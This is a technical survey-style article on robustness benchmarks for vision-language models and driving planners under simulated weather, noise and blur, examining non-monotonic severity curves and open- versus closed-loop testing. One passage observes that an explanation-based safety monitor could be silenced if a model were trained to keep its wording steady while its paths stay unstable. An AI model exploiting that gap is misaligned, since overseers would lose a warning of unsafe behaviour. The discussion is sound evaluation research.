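On average, the nine models lost more accuracy at higher severity levels. They lost about 0.7, 1.9 and 4.5 points on MMBench at the three levels, and about 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 points on MMMU-Pro. Individual curves followed this order much less consistently. Saxena and colleagues count a violation whenever a model loses more accuracy at one level than at the next, and they found violations in 30.2 percent of the curves on MMBench and 56.1 percent on MMMU-Pro.

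They also computed Spearman's rank correlation between severity and lost accuracy, which is 1 if the loss always rises with severity, −1 if it always falls, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. It averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. For DriveVLM's path error, the correlation with severity would be 1 in snow and −1 in rain.

The table shows the average accuracy lost on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the families.

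| Perturbation | Qwen3-VL, low / middle / high | InternVL3.5, low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging the image) | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |

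Mild frosted-glass blur lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by 7.0 points, while the strongest JPEG compression lowered them by 0.3. Across all nine models, mild glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points. The largest drop in the study was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B under the strongest upsampling. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how bad a picture looks only weakly predicts how hard it is for a model, and that the models are especially sensitive to changes in spatial structure.

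The glass blur results violate monotonicity, since the damage shrinks as the level rises. The comparison between glass blur and JPEG compression is not a violation, because nobody had matched the levels of the two corruptions, but it does show that a "low" label doesn't guarantee a small effect.

Some of the apparent sensitivity to spatial changes may come from labels that no longer match the altered image. Turning the image upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 graded perturbations did at high severity. Mirroring it lowered scores by 6.9 points, and inverting the colors by 10.1. Mirroring changes the right answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting the colors changes the right answer to a question about the color of a shirt.

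### Why a higher level can produce a better score

Chance is the simplest explanation for these reversals. Saxena and colleagues argue that they can't be sampling variance because every random seed was fixed. Fixed seeds mean that a second run on the same questions would give the same result, but they don't show that another 869 questions would produce the same reversals. A single question, worth 0.12 percentage points, is enough to create one.

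A rough calculation suggests how many violations chance could produce. If a corruption has no effect at any level, the three scores will fall in random order. Only one of the six possible orders is fully correct, so (ignoring ties) the probability of a violation is

$$1-\frac{1}{3!} = \frac{5}{6}$$

On MMBench, 25 percent of the combinations of model and perturbation lost at most one point even at the high level. Another 23 percent or so lost at most one point at the middle level but more at the high one. If the order is random among all three levels in the first group, and between the lower two in the second, then about

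$$0.25\cdot\frac{5}{6}+0.23\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.32$$

or 32 percent of the curves will break the order. The observed rate was 30.2 percent. Chance among nearly harmless corruptions could therefore account for almost all of it. The same calculation gives about 47 percent for MMMU-Pro, somewhat below the observed 56.1, though that sample is smaller and so its scores are noisier.

The decline in DriveVLM's path error in rain is harder to judge, because *RoboDriveVLM* reports no margins of error. If the change between easy and hard rain varied from drive to drive with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters, the 95 percent margin of error for 250 drives would be $1.96 \times 0.3/\sqrt{250} \approx 0.037$ meters, so a decline of 0.04 meters would be barely distinguishable from chance.

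Badly ordered severity levels better explain the results for frosted-glass blur. The reversal is too consistent to dismiss as noise. Gemma-3-12B also loses 10.7 points at the low level, 8.2 at the middle and 5.5 at the high. This corruption scrambles neighboring pixels and blurs the result, but the listed settings change only the amount of blur, from 0.5 to 0.9 to 1.3. If the scrambling stays the same, more blur may smooth the scrambled edges, making objects easiest to recognize at the "high" level.

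Rain is less clear, but its three levels in RoboDriveBench are probably about equally hard for most of these planners, with chance deciding the order. Four of the benchmark's seven out-of-order path-error curves are for rain, and the planners improve at different steps. The camera-only RoboDriveVLM improved from middle to hard rain (0.53 to 0.52 meters), while the version with LiDAR and radar improved from easy to middle (0.41 to 0.40) and then got worse. If one level were simply mislabeled, the planners should tend to improve at the same step. The camera rain filter may help make the levels similarly hard, because streaks and haze have opposite effects on edges.

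Information can also survive up to a threshold and then disappear, as it does with pixelation. At the middle level, each block covers about two pixels in each direction, so a traffic light 20 pixels wide still spans ten blocks. At the high level, it spans four. The Qwen3-VL models lost 0.4 points at the middle level and 6.1 at the high level.

RoboDriveVLM with all its sensors has an even sharper threshold in darkness. Its path error was 0.39 meters at the easy level, 0.40 at the middle level and 0.91 at the hard level, while its collision rate was 0.14, 0.14 and 0.46 percent. A benchmark that stopped at the middle level would have made the model look almost perfectly robust to darkness. Performance barely changes below a threshold like this, so chance can easily put two levels there in the wrong order.

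A curve may also be flat because the model has a source of information besides the image. OpenEMMA receives one front-camera image and the car's speed and curvature over the past five seconds. Its path error stayed between 1.07 and 1.11 meters in all 18 sensor settings. A planner can get a similar result in any weather by assuming that the car will keep moving roughly as it has been.

OpenEMMA's error was lower on clean scenes, at 0.95 meters. Its error was 1.06 to 1.10 meters even under the five prompt corruptions, which left the images untouched, so the difference may come from something about the clean run itself rather than from harm done by slight corruption. Repeating the clean run would be an easy way to check.

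DriveVLM receives the car's path over the last two seconds. If heavy rain makes the planner rely more on that path and less on the images, its planned path could move closer to the recorded one. The path error would then fall, even though the planner had become less able to react to a new obstacle.

On MMMU-Pro, the images raised the models' accuracy by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the gain was 7.1 points, and its accuracy improved in 74 percent of the 133 corrupted settings. The model still used the images, since corrupting them changed some of its answers, slightly more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

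### What resizing does to a severity level

The severity level describes the image that the benchmark supplies, but the model's software often resizes that image before the encoder processes it. Shrinking a picture by averaging blocks of $k \times k$ pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of $k$:

$$\sigma_{\text{after}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{before}}}{k}$$

The three levels of Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench have standard deviations of about 5, 15 and 26 brightness steps out of 255. If a model's software shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width, these fall to about 1.3, 3.8 and 6.4, so the strongest noise is only slightly stronger than the weakest was before. The same three levels can therefore differ greatly for one model and only slightly for another. Shrinking doesn't remove fog in the same way, because fog affects neighboring pixels alike.

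The most puzzling result in VLM-RobustBench comes from upsampling, which enlarges the picture 1.5, 3 or 6 times. Enlargement alone removes no information, yet on MMBench the highest setting eliminated 65.6 percent of the benefit of having an image. Saxena and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that interpolation disrupts the small patches into which an encoder divides the picture, but they didn't test this directly.

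The loss could also occur when the model's software shrinks the enlarged picture or cuts it into pieces. Or the benchmark's program may crop the enlarged picture to its original size. At the highest level, this would leave one thirty-sixth of the scene, and the models would be failing because most of the picture was gone. Saving the pixels that reach the encoder would show which explanation is right.

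### How to separate the explanations

If performance rises with severity, a researcher should first repeat the test with new drives and new random seeds to check that the result isn't due to chance. If the result repeats, further checks can narrow down the cause.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | new drives, new seeds | the reversal moves or disappears |
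| Badly ordered levels | people answer the same questions at each level | people also do better at the "harder" level |
| Threshold | more levels between the existing ones | scores are flat, then fall at the same point in every repeat |
| Image not used | a black image or a photograph of another street | the score hardly changes |
| Resizing | the same corrupted scenes at several image sizes | the reversal depends on the size |

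Agreement between models can't replace the test with people, because models that share a type of encoder or a resizing method may all fail in the same unusual way. The severity levels would then look badly ordered even if they were ordered correctly.

The most useful check of DriveVLM in rain would be to keep the recorded two-second path but replace the camera images with ones from another street. If the path error were still about 0.75 meters, the images in hard rain would contribute almost nothing to that score. If it rose to 1.5 meters, DriveVLM would still get useful information from the images, and the rain filter would be a more likely cause of the reversal. Testing ten rain densities instead of three would then show whether the error really declines as rain gets heavier.

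### What makes the curve flatter?

Additional sensors had the clearest effect in RoboDriveBench. In fog, the path error of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM rose from 0.43 meters on clean scenes to 0.75 at the hard level, but with LiDAR and radar it rose only from 0.39 to 0.44. The sensors didn't help at the hard level of darkness, where the error was 0.91 meters with them and 0.89 without. LiDAR supplies its own light, and the benchmark left its data unchanged in the dark, so the planner had evidently not learned to rely on it when the cameras failed.

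*RoboDriveVLM* also evaluates test-time adaptation, a form of driving-specific training that changes the model shortly before the test without using correct answers. The planner produces one path from the cameras, one from LiDAR and one from all sensors together. The path it rates most probable becomes the training target. The adaptation uses 32 samples from the test data. The table compares the results at the hard level.

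| Hard level | Path error, before → after adaptation (m) | Collision rate, before → after adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.46 → 0.32 |
| Brightness | 0.43 → 0.45 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| Snow | 0.43 → 0.45 | 0.18 → 0.14 |
| Fog | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.21 → 0.15 |
| Rain | 0.42 → 0.46 | 0.19 → 0.15 |
| Motion blur | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.18 → 0.15 |

Adaptation lowered the collision rate in all six cases but raised the path error in five. In some conditions, it also made the collision rate change less with severity. In fog, the rate rose from 0.14 percent at the easy level to 0.21 percent at the hard level without adaptation, but only from 0.14 to 0.15 percent with it. Except in darkness, these improvements amount to only about two to three frames each. The planner could also adapt to the test conditions in advance, which a car entering a fog bank could not do.

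More reasoning before answering didn't make general VLMs reliably more robust. Averaged over all 133 settings of VLM-RobustBench, Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 2.5 points on MMBench when it answered directly, and its "Thinking" version lost 3.0. On MMMU-Pro, it lost about 0.5 points when it answered directly, and the Thinking version lost about 3.8. The Thinking version had more accuracy to lose on MMMU-Pro, because it scored 50.0 percent on clean images, compared with 35.2 percent for direct answers.

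Larger models weren't consistently more robust either. Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest mean corruption error on MMBench, at 62.9 percent of Gemma-3-12B's. But its error on clean images was also 63 percent of Gemma's, so nearly all of its lead came from higher accuracy on clean images.

The detailed results at each severity level cover open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and planners built on LLaVA-Interleave, an open model from 2024. The only proprietary model that Saxena and colleagues name in their conference summary of VLM-RobustBench is GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. A larger model might stay accurate in heavier fog or deeper darkness, but these experiments don't show at what severity its accuracy would start to drop in a driving scene.

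## Do worse answers mean worse driving?

A car can drive correctly even when its model answers a question about the street wrongly, and it can hit a pedestrian the model correctly mentioned. A benchmark score is therefore informative about driving only if the effects of a degraded image reach the car's movement. In fog, for example, the image loses information, the model misdescribes the scene and plans a different path, and the car moves differently. Researchers have tested each link in this sequence, but mostly in separate studies with different models and scenes.

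### From the picture to the answer

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, tested whether the damage to an image predicts the errors in what a model writes about it. They degraded Cityscapes photographs with low light, motion blur and occlusion by a rectangle, each at three ordered levels. They measured the damage with segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or person. The score for each class is the area where prediction and label overlap, divided by the area that either covers, and the overall score is the average across classes.

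They then asked three vision-language models questions about the same images, including whether it was safe to proceed. The table compares the results of DeepLabV3+, a segmentation model, with CLIP's answers to the safety question.

| Corruption | Segmentation score (%), clean / 1 / 2 / 3 | CLIP's wrong safety answers (%), clean / 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Low light | 77 / 73 / 48 / 26 | 58 / 60 / 68 / 78 |
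| Motion blur | 77 / 73 / 59 / 43 | 58 / 52 / 24 / 36 |
| Occlusion | 77 / 66 / 58 / 41 | 58 / 46 / 42 / 32 |

Across the ten conditions, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.1. Cheng and Li conclude that segmentation quality is a poor predictor of how reliable the language output is. But the weak correlation combines two opposite trends. As segmentation got worse, CLIP's errors rose in low light but fell under blur and occlusion. CLIP was wrong on 58 percent of the clean images, worse than chance, so it had no ability to judge safety for the corruptions to damage. Blur and occlusion may simply have pushed it toward the answer that was more often right.

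Other scores had little room to get worse. CLIP left out at least one safety-critical object in 94 percent of the clean images. Qwen2-VL failed the safety question on every clean image, mainly because only 4 percent of its responses contained a decision that the scoring program could read. Nearly all the published rates for omissions and safety answers are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 images per condition and a margin of error of up to 14 points.

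The VLMs also never received the segmentation output, so the experiment doesn't test how a segmentation error would affect a VLM's answer. It only compares how the two models respond to the same image degradation. Averaging the segmentation score over classes hides large differences between them. In the darkest images, several safety-critical classes scored close to zero while large areas such as road remained recognizable. The segmentation score for the pedestrian ahead might predict the safety answer much better than the average does.

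### Do models that answer better also plan better?

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 13 models, ten of them built for driving, with the paths those models planned. They sorted the objects in 850 nuScenes scenes by their effect on the car. A green light at an intersection is "active" because it is the reason the car proceeds. A pedestrian waiting at the curb is "dormant" and would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car well to the side is a "distractor". They used these labels to write 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The benchmark isn't graded, and it doesn't alter the images.

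The path errors in the table are averages over three seconds. Random guessing would get 45.8 percent of the questions right.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 1.79 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 62.9% | 7.71 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 m |

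The correlation between answer accuracy and path error was only −0.1 across all 13 models. A strongly negative correlation would have meant that better answers went with better paths. With so few models, the 95 percent range runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link in either direction is still possible.

A comparison between models also reflects what their developers trained them to do. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same language backbone as Cosmos-Reason-2. Its accuracy on questions is 33.7 points lower, but its path error is about a quarter smaller. Chembu and colleagues count unreadable responses as wrong, so a model that no longer reliably answers yes or no scores badly even if it perceives the scene correctly. The result shows that ranking models by their answers can't replace ranking them by their paths, but it doesn't show whether a given model plans worse in the scenes it describes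 worse.

Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan paths for changed scenes and scored them against 1,000 reference paths. For changes that affect the next three seconds, the average error was 4.46 meters, compared with 3.70 for the scene as recorded. Some models kept their original path, some swerved wildly and some stopped by default. But only the text described the change, so a planner that relies on its cameras will fail the test if the text describes a red light and the picture shows a green one, even though relying on the cameras might be safer on a real road.

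### When the explanation changes, the path changes

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested a single model, Alpamayo R1, under graded perturbations. This earlier relative of Alpamayo-1.5 writes a sentence explaining its decision and plans 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios, once clean and once under each of eight perturbations, for about 18,000 trials. Noise has four levels, given by its standard deviation in brightness steps, and fog has two, with visibility of about 500 and 100 meters. Darkness and brightness have one setting each.

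In the table, an explanation counts as changed if any word differs from the explanation for the clean image. A path counts as shifted if its distance from the path for the clean image exceeds a threshold. In the last two columns, a changed explanation counts as an alarm for a shifted path.

| Perturbation | Path error | Explanations changed | Paths shifted | Shifted paths caught | False alarms among the rest |
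|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | | | | |
| Noise 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Noise 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% |
| Noise 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% |
| Noise 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Dark | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
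| Bright | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% |

The error rises with every level of noise and fog. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the noise results, with a slope of 0.0048 meters per unit of noise. But the increases between levels get larger, from 0.06 to 0.09 to 0.14 meters, so extending the line to stronger noise would probably underestimate the error.

The main finding is that the path moved 5.3 times as far when the explanation changed, an average of 21.8 meters compared with 4.1 meters when it stayed the same. In one example, the model stopped mentioning the vehicle ahead, and its output was to carry on, on the grounds that nothing needed its attention.

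These distances are not what they seem, because the formula adds up the movement of the whole path:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert \hat{p}_t^{\,\text{clean}}-\hat{p}_t^{\,\text{perturbed}}\rVert^2}$$

If all 64 positions move by the same distance $d$, then $D = \sqrt{64}\,d = 8d$. A value of 21.8 meters corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.7 meters per position, and 4.1 meters to about 0.5. The ratio between the two values is still 5.3. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe their threshold of 5 meters as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but a uniform shift of about 0.6 meters reaches it.

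A changed explanation is good evidence that the plan is unstable but much weaker evidence that it is wrong, because a path can shift without getting worse. Noise at level 10 changed 18 percent of the explanations, and the paths in those scenes moved 12.8 times as far as in the others. But the average error rose by only 0.01 meters, so the new paths were on the whole about as close to the recorded drive as the old ones. In ExceptionDrive, too, the planner that changed its path the most was not the safest.

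Chance may account for some of the instability. Alpamayo R1 chooses its words partly at random and builds its path from random noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run, but an explanation of a different length may use a different number of random draws, so the path would start from different noise. Running the clean images with several seeds would show how far the path moves when the explanation changes but the image stays the same.

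The reported correlation between changed explanations and path shifts across the eight perturbations is 0.99, mostly because stronger perturbations increase both. The correlations within a single perturbation are more informative because every scene receives the same treatment. They range from 0.64 in light fog to 0.38 under the strongest noise, so the relationship is real but weakens as the image gets worse.

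As an alarm, the signal would have caught 566 of the 944 shifted paths in heavy fog, with about 107 false alarms. A car couldn't use it in this form, because it has no clean copy of the foggy scene for comparing explanations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from successive frames instead, but they haven't tested this. The wording of a single explanation gives no warning, because the model described the lane ahead as clear in equally confident terms when the image was corrupted.

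Running the model without letting it write an explanation raised the path error from 2.01 to 2.31 meters on clean images, and by a similar amount under every perturbation. The model planned better when it wrote an explanation, but this may simply be because it had learned to plan after writing one.

### What happens when someone edits the explanation?

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested directly whether the path depends on the explanation. They kept the images fixed, replaced the text that a model had written with an edited version, and let the model plan from there. Any change of wording might move the path a little, so for each scene they subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase caused:

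$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the new path and the one planned from the original text. The table gives the average $\Delta$ in meters for four models. Its last row gives the shift when the researchers blanked the cameras. ORION's results come from 799 nuScenes scenes, and the other three models' results come from 349 driving events in an NVIDIA dataset.

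| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

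AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text that gave the wrong decision. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to the text's meaning, and even its largest shift was about a fifth of that caused by blanking the cameras. Chembu and colleagues had found that contradictory explanations left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged, but they tested this on only one scene.

A shift of 0.64 meters is small compared with what some of the edits require. If a car is going 10 meters per second and an edit changes the text from keeping speed to stopping, braking at 3 meters per second squared would make its path over 6.4 seconds differ from the original by about 18 meters on average. Other edits, such as moving slightly left instead of right, require a shift of only a meter or so. The averages can't show whether the model followed a few edits fully or all of them slightly.

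Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs in which the explanation mentioned going left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 nuScenes scenes. The Alpamayo models were close to chance, with 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1. The test may be unfair to them because their explanations often describe a slight nudge around an obstacle. A car can nudge right and return to its lane within 6.4 seconds, or end up on the left because the road bends. AutoVLA's explanations seem to describe larger maneuvers, since its "left" and "right" paths ended about 7 meters apart.

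In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck. In all 425 cases, the new explanation no longer relied on the object. The new path did not always match the new explanation, but they don't report how often the two disagreed.

### Do these findings conflict?

*Lost in Fog* found that explanations and paths change together, but that editing the explanations had little effect on the paths. Both can be true if a damaged image changes the explanation and the path separately.

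Suppose a model's image encoder misses the vehicle ahead in 30 of 100 foggy scenes. In those 30, the explanation no longer mentions the vehicle and the planned path no longer slows down. Neither changes in the other 70, so the explanation perfectly predicts the path. But if the model plans its path from the encoder's output alone, writing the vehicle back into the explanation will not make the car brake. AutoVLA's results fit this pattern, since its paths usually agree with its stated direction but barely change when someone rewrites the decision. The driving instruction it receives could produce that agreement by itself.

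Both studies tested Alpamayo R1, so their results can be roughly compared. In *Lost in Fog*, the model's path shifted by about 2.2 meters more per position when its explanation changed. In the other study, rewriting the decision shifted the path by 0.48 meters, about a fifth as much. This fraction is only a guide, because the studies used different scenes and slightly different averages. It suggests that the text has some effect on the path, but that most of the extra shift seen with a changed explanation has another cause.

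The correlation in CausalDriveBench measures whether models that answer better also plan better. This correlation across models could easily be absent even if each model planned bad paths in the same scenes it described badly.

A safety monitor can work as long as explanations and paths change together, even if the explanations don't affect the paths. That isn't enough for a person who wants to know why the car braked, because the explanation may give a reason that the planner didn't use. And because the two change together through a common cause, a developer who trained the model to keep its wording steady in fog would stop the monitor from raising alarms, even if the paths were as unstable as before.

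### From a planned path to a moving car

The path errors so far are all open-loop, as are those in RoboDriveBench, so no mistake has consequences.

A simple case shows what this leaves out. Suppose a planner makes a new plan every half second, and each plan puts the car an extra $b = 0.1$ meters to the right of where it should be. Let $e_n$ be the car's total offset after $n$ plans, and let $a$ be the share of the old offset that remains after the planner reacts to what it now sees:

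$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + b$$

| Planner's reaction to its offset | $a$ | Offset after 0.5 s | After 2.5 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects half of it | 0.5 | 0.10 m | 0.19 m | 0.20 m |
| Doesn't notice it | 1.0 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| Makes it worse | 1.2 | 0.10 m | 0.74 m | 2.60 m |

An open-loop test measures only $b$ and gives all three planners the same error of 0.1 meters. In closed loop, one stays in its lane and another leaves it within five seconds. A planner can make its offset worse if its training data contain few views from the edge of a lane, because its mistakes then take it into situations it handles badly. Fog may increase $b$ by making each plan less accurate, or it may increase $a$ by hiding the lane lines that the planner needs to correct itself. The second effect is more dangerous, and an open-loop test can't detect it.

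He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, made the comparison for the 3-billion-parameter version of Impromptu VLA, which receives one front-camera image plus text describing the car's state and its movements over the last three seconds. They used nuScenes for the open-loop test and NeuroNCAP for the closed-loop test. NeuroNCAP is a photorealistic simulator that puts other vehicles on a collision course or in the car's way, and its best possible safety score is 5. They ran each scenario 30 times and gave no credit when the car left the drivable area.

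| Image | Open-loop path error | Closed-loop safety score | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Random noise instead of the image | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| No image | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Detail reduced by 50% | 0.316 m | 1.473 | 78.0% |
| Detail reduced by 75% | 0.318 m | 1.132 | 83.9% |
| Detail reduced by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |

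The three reductions in detail form an ordered scale. Over the whole scale, the open-loop error rose by less than 3 percent, while the safety score fell by almost a third. With only the open-loop measure, a benchmark would have made the model look robust. The car's past movement is probably enough to predict how most recorded drives continue, but it can't reveal a stopped vehicle ahead. In one scenario with a stopped vehicle, the model slowed down with the image but drove on without it.

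He and colleagues conclude that vision matters more in closed loop. Their experiment provides limited evidence on this, because the model collided in 76.6 percent of scenarios with a perfect image and in 79.3 percent with none, so even a perfect image evidently prevented few collisions. The car also did worse with a very coarse image than with no image, so a poor image can apparently mislead the planner.

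Degrading the input sometimes improved the results. He and colleagues divided the encoded picture into blocks and rearranged them at random, and one version of this raised the safety score to 1.680. They suggest that the jumbled scene made the model drive more cautiously. If so, a higher safety score can come from worse vision. The increase could also be due to chance, since they give no margins of error.

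Language models that write commands instead of paths need another step to turn those commands into vehicle controls. In Zhang, Jin and colleagues' *BENCH2ADVLM* (2025), a second language model translated commands from four driving VLMs into steering, throttle and brake signals in the CARLA simulator. The VLMs completed between 3 and 13 percent of 220 routes without a violation. The best, OmniDrive, completed 13.0 percent with one translating model and 5.1 percent with another. Much of the result therefore depends on the translating model, which question-answering benchmarks do not include. When DriveLM could add a speed to commands such as "keep going straight", its success rate rose from 9.1 to 12.5 percent, which shows that a correct answer can fail on the road because it is too vague.

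The benchmark has no graded perturbations, but Zhang and colleagues generated 220 more dangerous scenarios, in which OmniDrive's success rate with its better translator fell from 13.0 to 9.9 percent. They also tested the models on small robots that followed lanes in an indoor model town. The routes were much simpler, and OmniDrive completed more than 80 percent of its runs, while DriveLM completed fewer than half.

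### Errors that outlast the fog

A mistake can carry forward through a model's memory as well as through the car's position. A model that keeps its earlier answers may continue to rely on wrong ones after the view has cleared.

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Iterative Refinement and the DIQ-H Benchmark for Evaluating VLM Robustness*, tested models with video sequences and a series of questions. In one arrangement, motion blur, sensor noise or video compression degrades the first frames, and the later frames are clean. The recovery rate, which is the percentage of sequences with errors in which the model's final answer is right, was 78.5 percent for GPT-4o, 58.3 for Qwen2-VL-72B and 38.9 for Phi-3-Vision. These are general-purpose models from 2024, and the questions don't concern driving in particular.

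Some of the failures aren't due to memory, because the last question may be hard even with a clear frame. Asking the same question with only the clean frames would separate the effect of memory from the difficulty of the question. The levels also differ between models, because the program sets the strength of the degradation from each model's recent errors. By the published formula, a model that makes more mistakes gets worse images, which would widen the gaps between models. GPT-4o also helped to produce the reference answers, 83.3 percent of which agreed with human-checked ones, so its lead may partly reflect agreement with itself.

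A test with a real car suggests that memory can also help. In *DrivingBench*, by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, language models control the steering, accelerator and brakes of a Toyota Corolla on a course marked by cones, with a human supervisor ready to brake. Each model gets up to three attempts in one continuous chat, so it can learn from its failures. GPT-6 Astra covered 49 percent of the course on its first attempt and finished on its second, taking 5 minutes and 22 seconds to drive 135 meters, or about 1.5 km/h. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 9, 10 and then 45 percent. Grok 4.6 never got beyond 11 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at 6 percent all three times. The leaderboard covers one course and one chat per model, with no graded changes to the weather, light or images, so it measures basic control of a car rather than robustness.

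## Do results on synthetic weather hold in real weather?

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated weather. For segmentation models, the average score under simulated corruptions predicts the score in real bad weather fairly well, although scores under some individual corruptions predict it poorly. There is less evidence for driving VLMs. The most direct comparison ranks models in simulated and real conditions but uses different videos and questions for each.

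### What synthetic weather leaves out

A typical rain filter adds streaks and haze. Real rain also wets the road, which makes asphalt reflect more like a mirror, so the car's headlights bounce forward instead of back to the camera and the lane markings fade. Trucks throw up spray that hides the area around them, which is often where the hazard is, and a filter that spreads haze evenly over the frame can't reproduce this. Drops on the lens stay in the same place from frame to frame. DriveBench simulates water on the lens as a separate corruption, but in real rain a camera gets drops, spray and reflections together.

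In *Release of Snowy Scenes*, Aksoy (2026) announced a dataset recorded in Finland and named disappearing road markings and false "ghost" objects among the problems that snow causes for automated vehicles.

At night, the camera itself behaves differently. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

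A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. With one-sixteenth of the light, it collects 625 photons and the ratio falls to 25. A program that darkens the daytime photograph by the same factor reduces the signal and the noise together, so the ratio stays near 100 unless the program also adds noise.

A real camera also compensates for the dark by using a longer exposure. Suppose automatic exposure lengthens the shutter time from 1 to 16 milliseconds. At the focal length used earlier, a cyclist crossing 10 meters ahead at 5 meters per second smears over about 10 pixels instead of less than one. The night picture may be fairly bright but blurred where something is moving.

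Other drivers also react to the weather. *Winter adverse driving dataset for autonomy in inclement winter weather* (2023) describes three years of recordings, including weather bad enough to change how an experienced driver drives. Applying a weather filter to a clear-day recording doesn't change the vehicles' speeds or the gaps between them, so the traffic still moves as it would on a dry road.

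Simulated weather may give misleading results even when it looks realistic. Hasan and Peng matched their synthetic rain and snow to real photographs, but they note that this doesn't test whether robustness rankings carry over to real weather.

### What real recordings lack

A real photograph of fog has no fog-free version of the same moment, so a model's lower score on foggy photographs may come from differences in the streets and traffic shown rather than from the fog.

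The severity of the weather in real recordings is also usually unknown. A photograph labeled "fog" may have been taken with visibility of 800 meters or 80, and few recordings include an instrument reading. Extreme weather is rare in these datasets because it seldom occurs and because, when it does, roads close or test drivers stay at home. Adding more recordings of ordinary rain does not make up for the lack of cloudbursts.

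Labels cause a less obvious problem. An annotator who has only the foggy photograph can't label a pedestrian whom the fog hides completely, so a model that also misses the pedestrian isn't penalized. Simulated fog has the opposite problem, because its labels are inherited from the clear image and include objects that nobody can see in the foggy one.

The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC; Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) eases the matching problem by pairing each of its 4,006 images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night, with a clear-weather image of roughly the same place. The road, the buildings and most signs are the same in both images, but the traffic is different. A VLM benchmark could therefore reuse the clear image's answer to "What is the speed limit?" but not its answer to "How many cars are there?"

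*IDD-AW* (2023) pairs each of its 5,000 frames from rain, fog, snow and low light with a near-infrared image of the same scene. The traffic matches, but both images were taken in the same bad weather, so the near-infrared image can't serve as a clean baseline.

### VLM benchmarks recorded in bad weather

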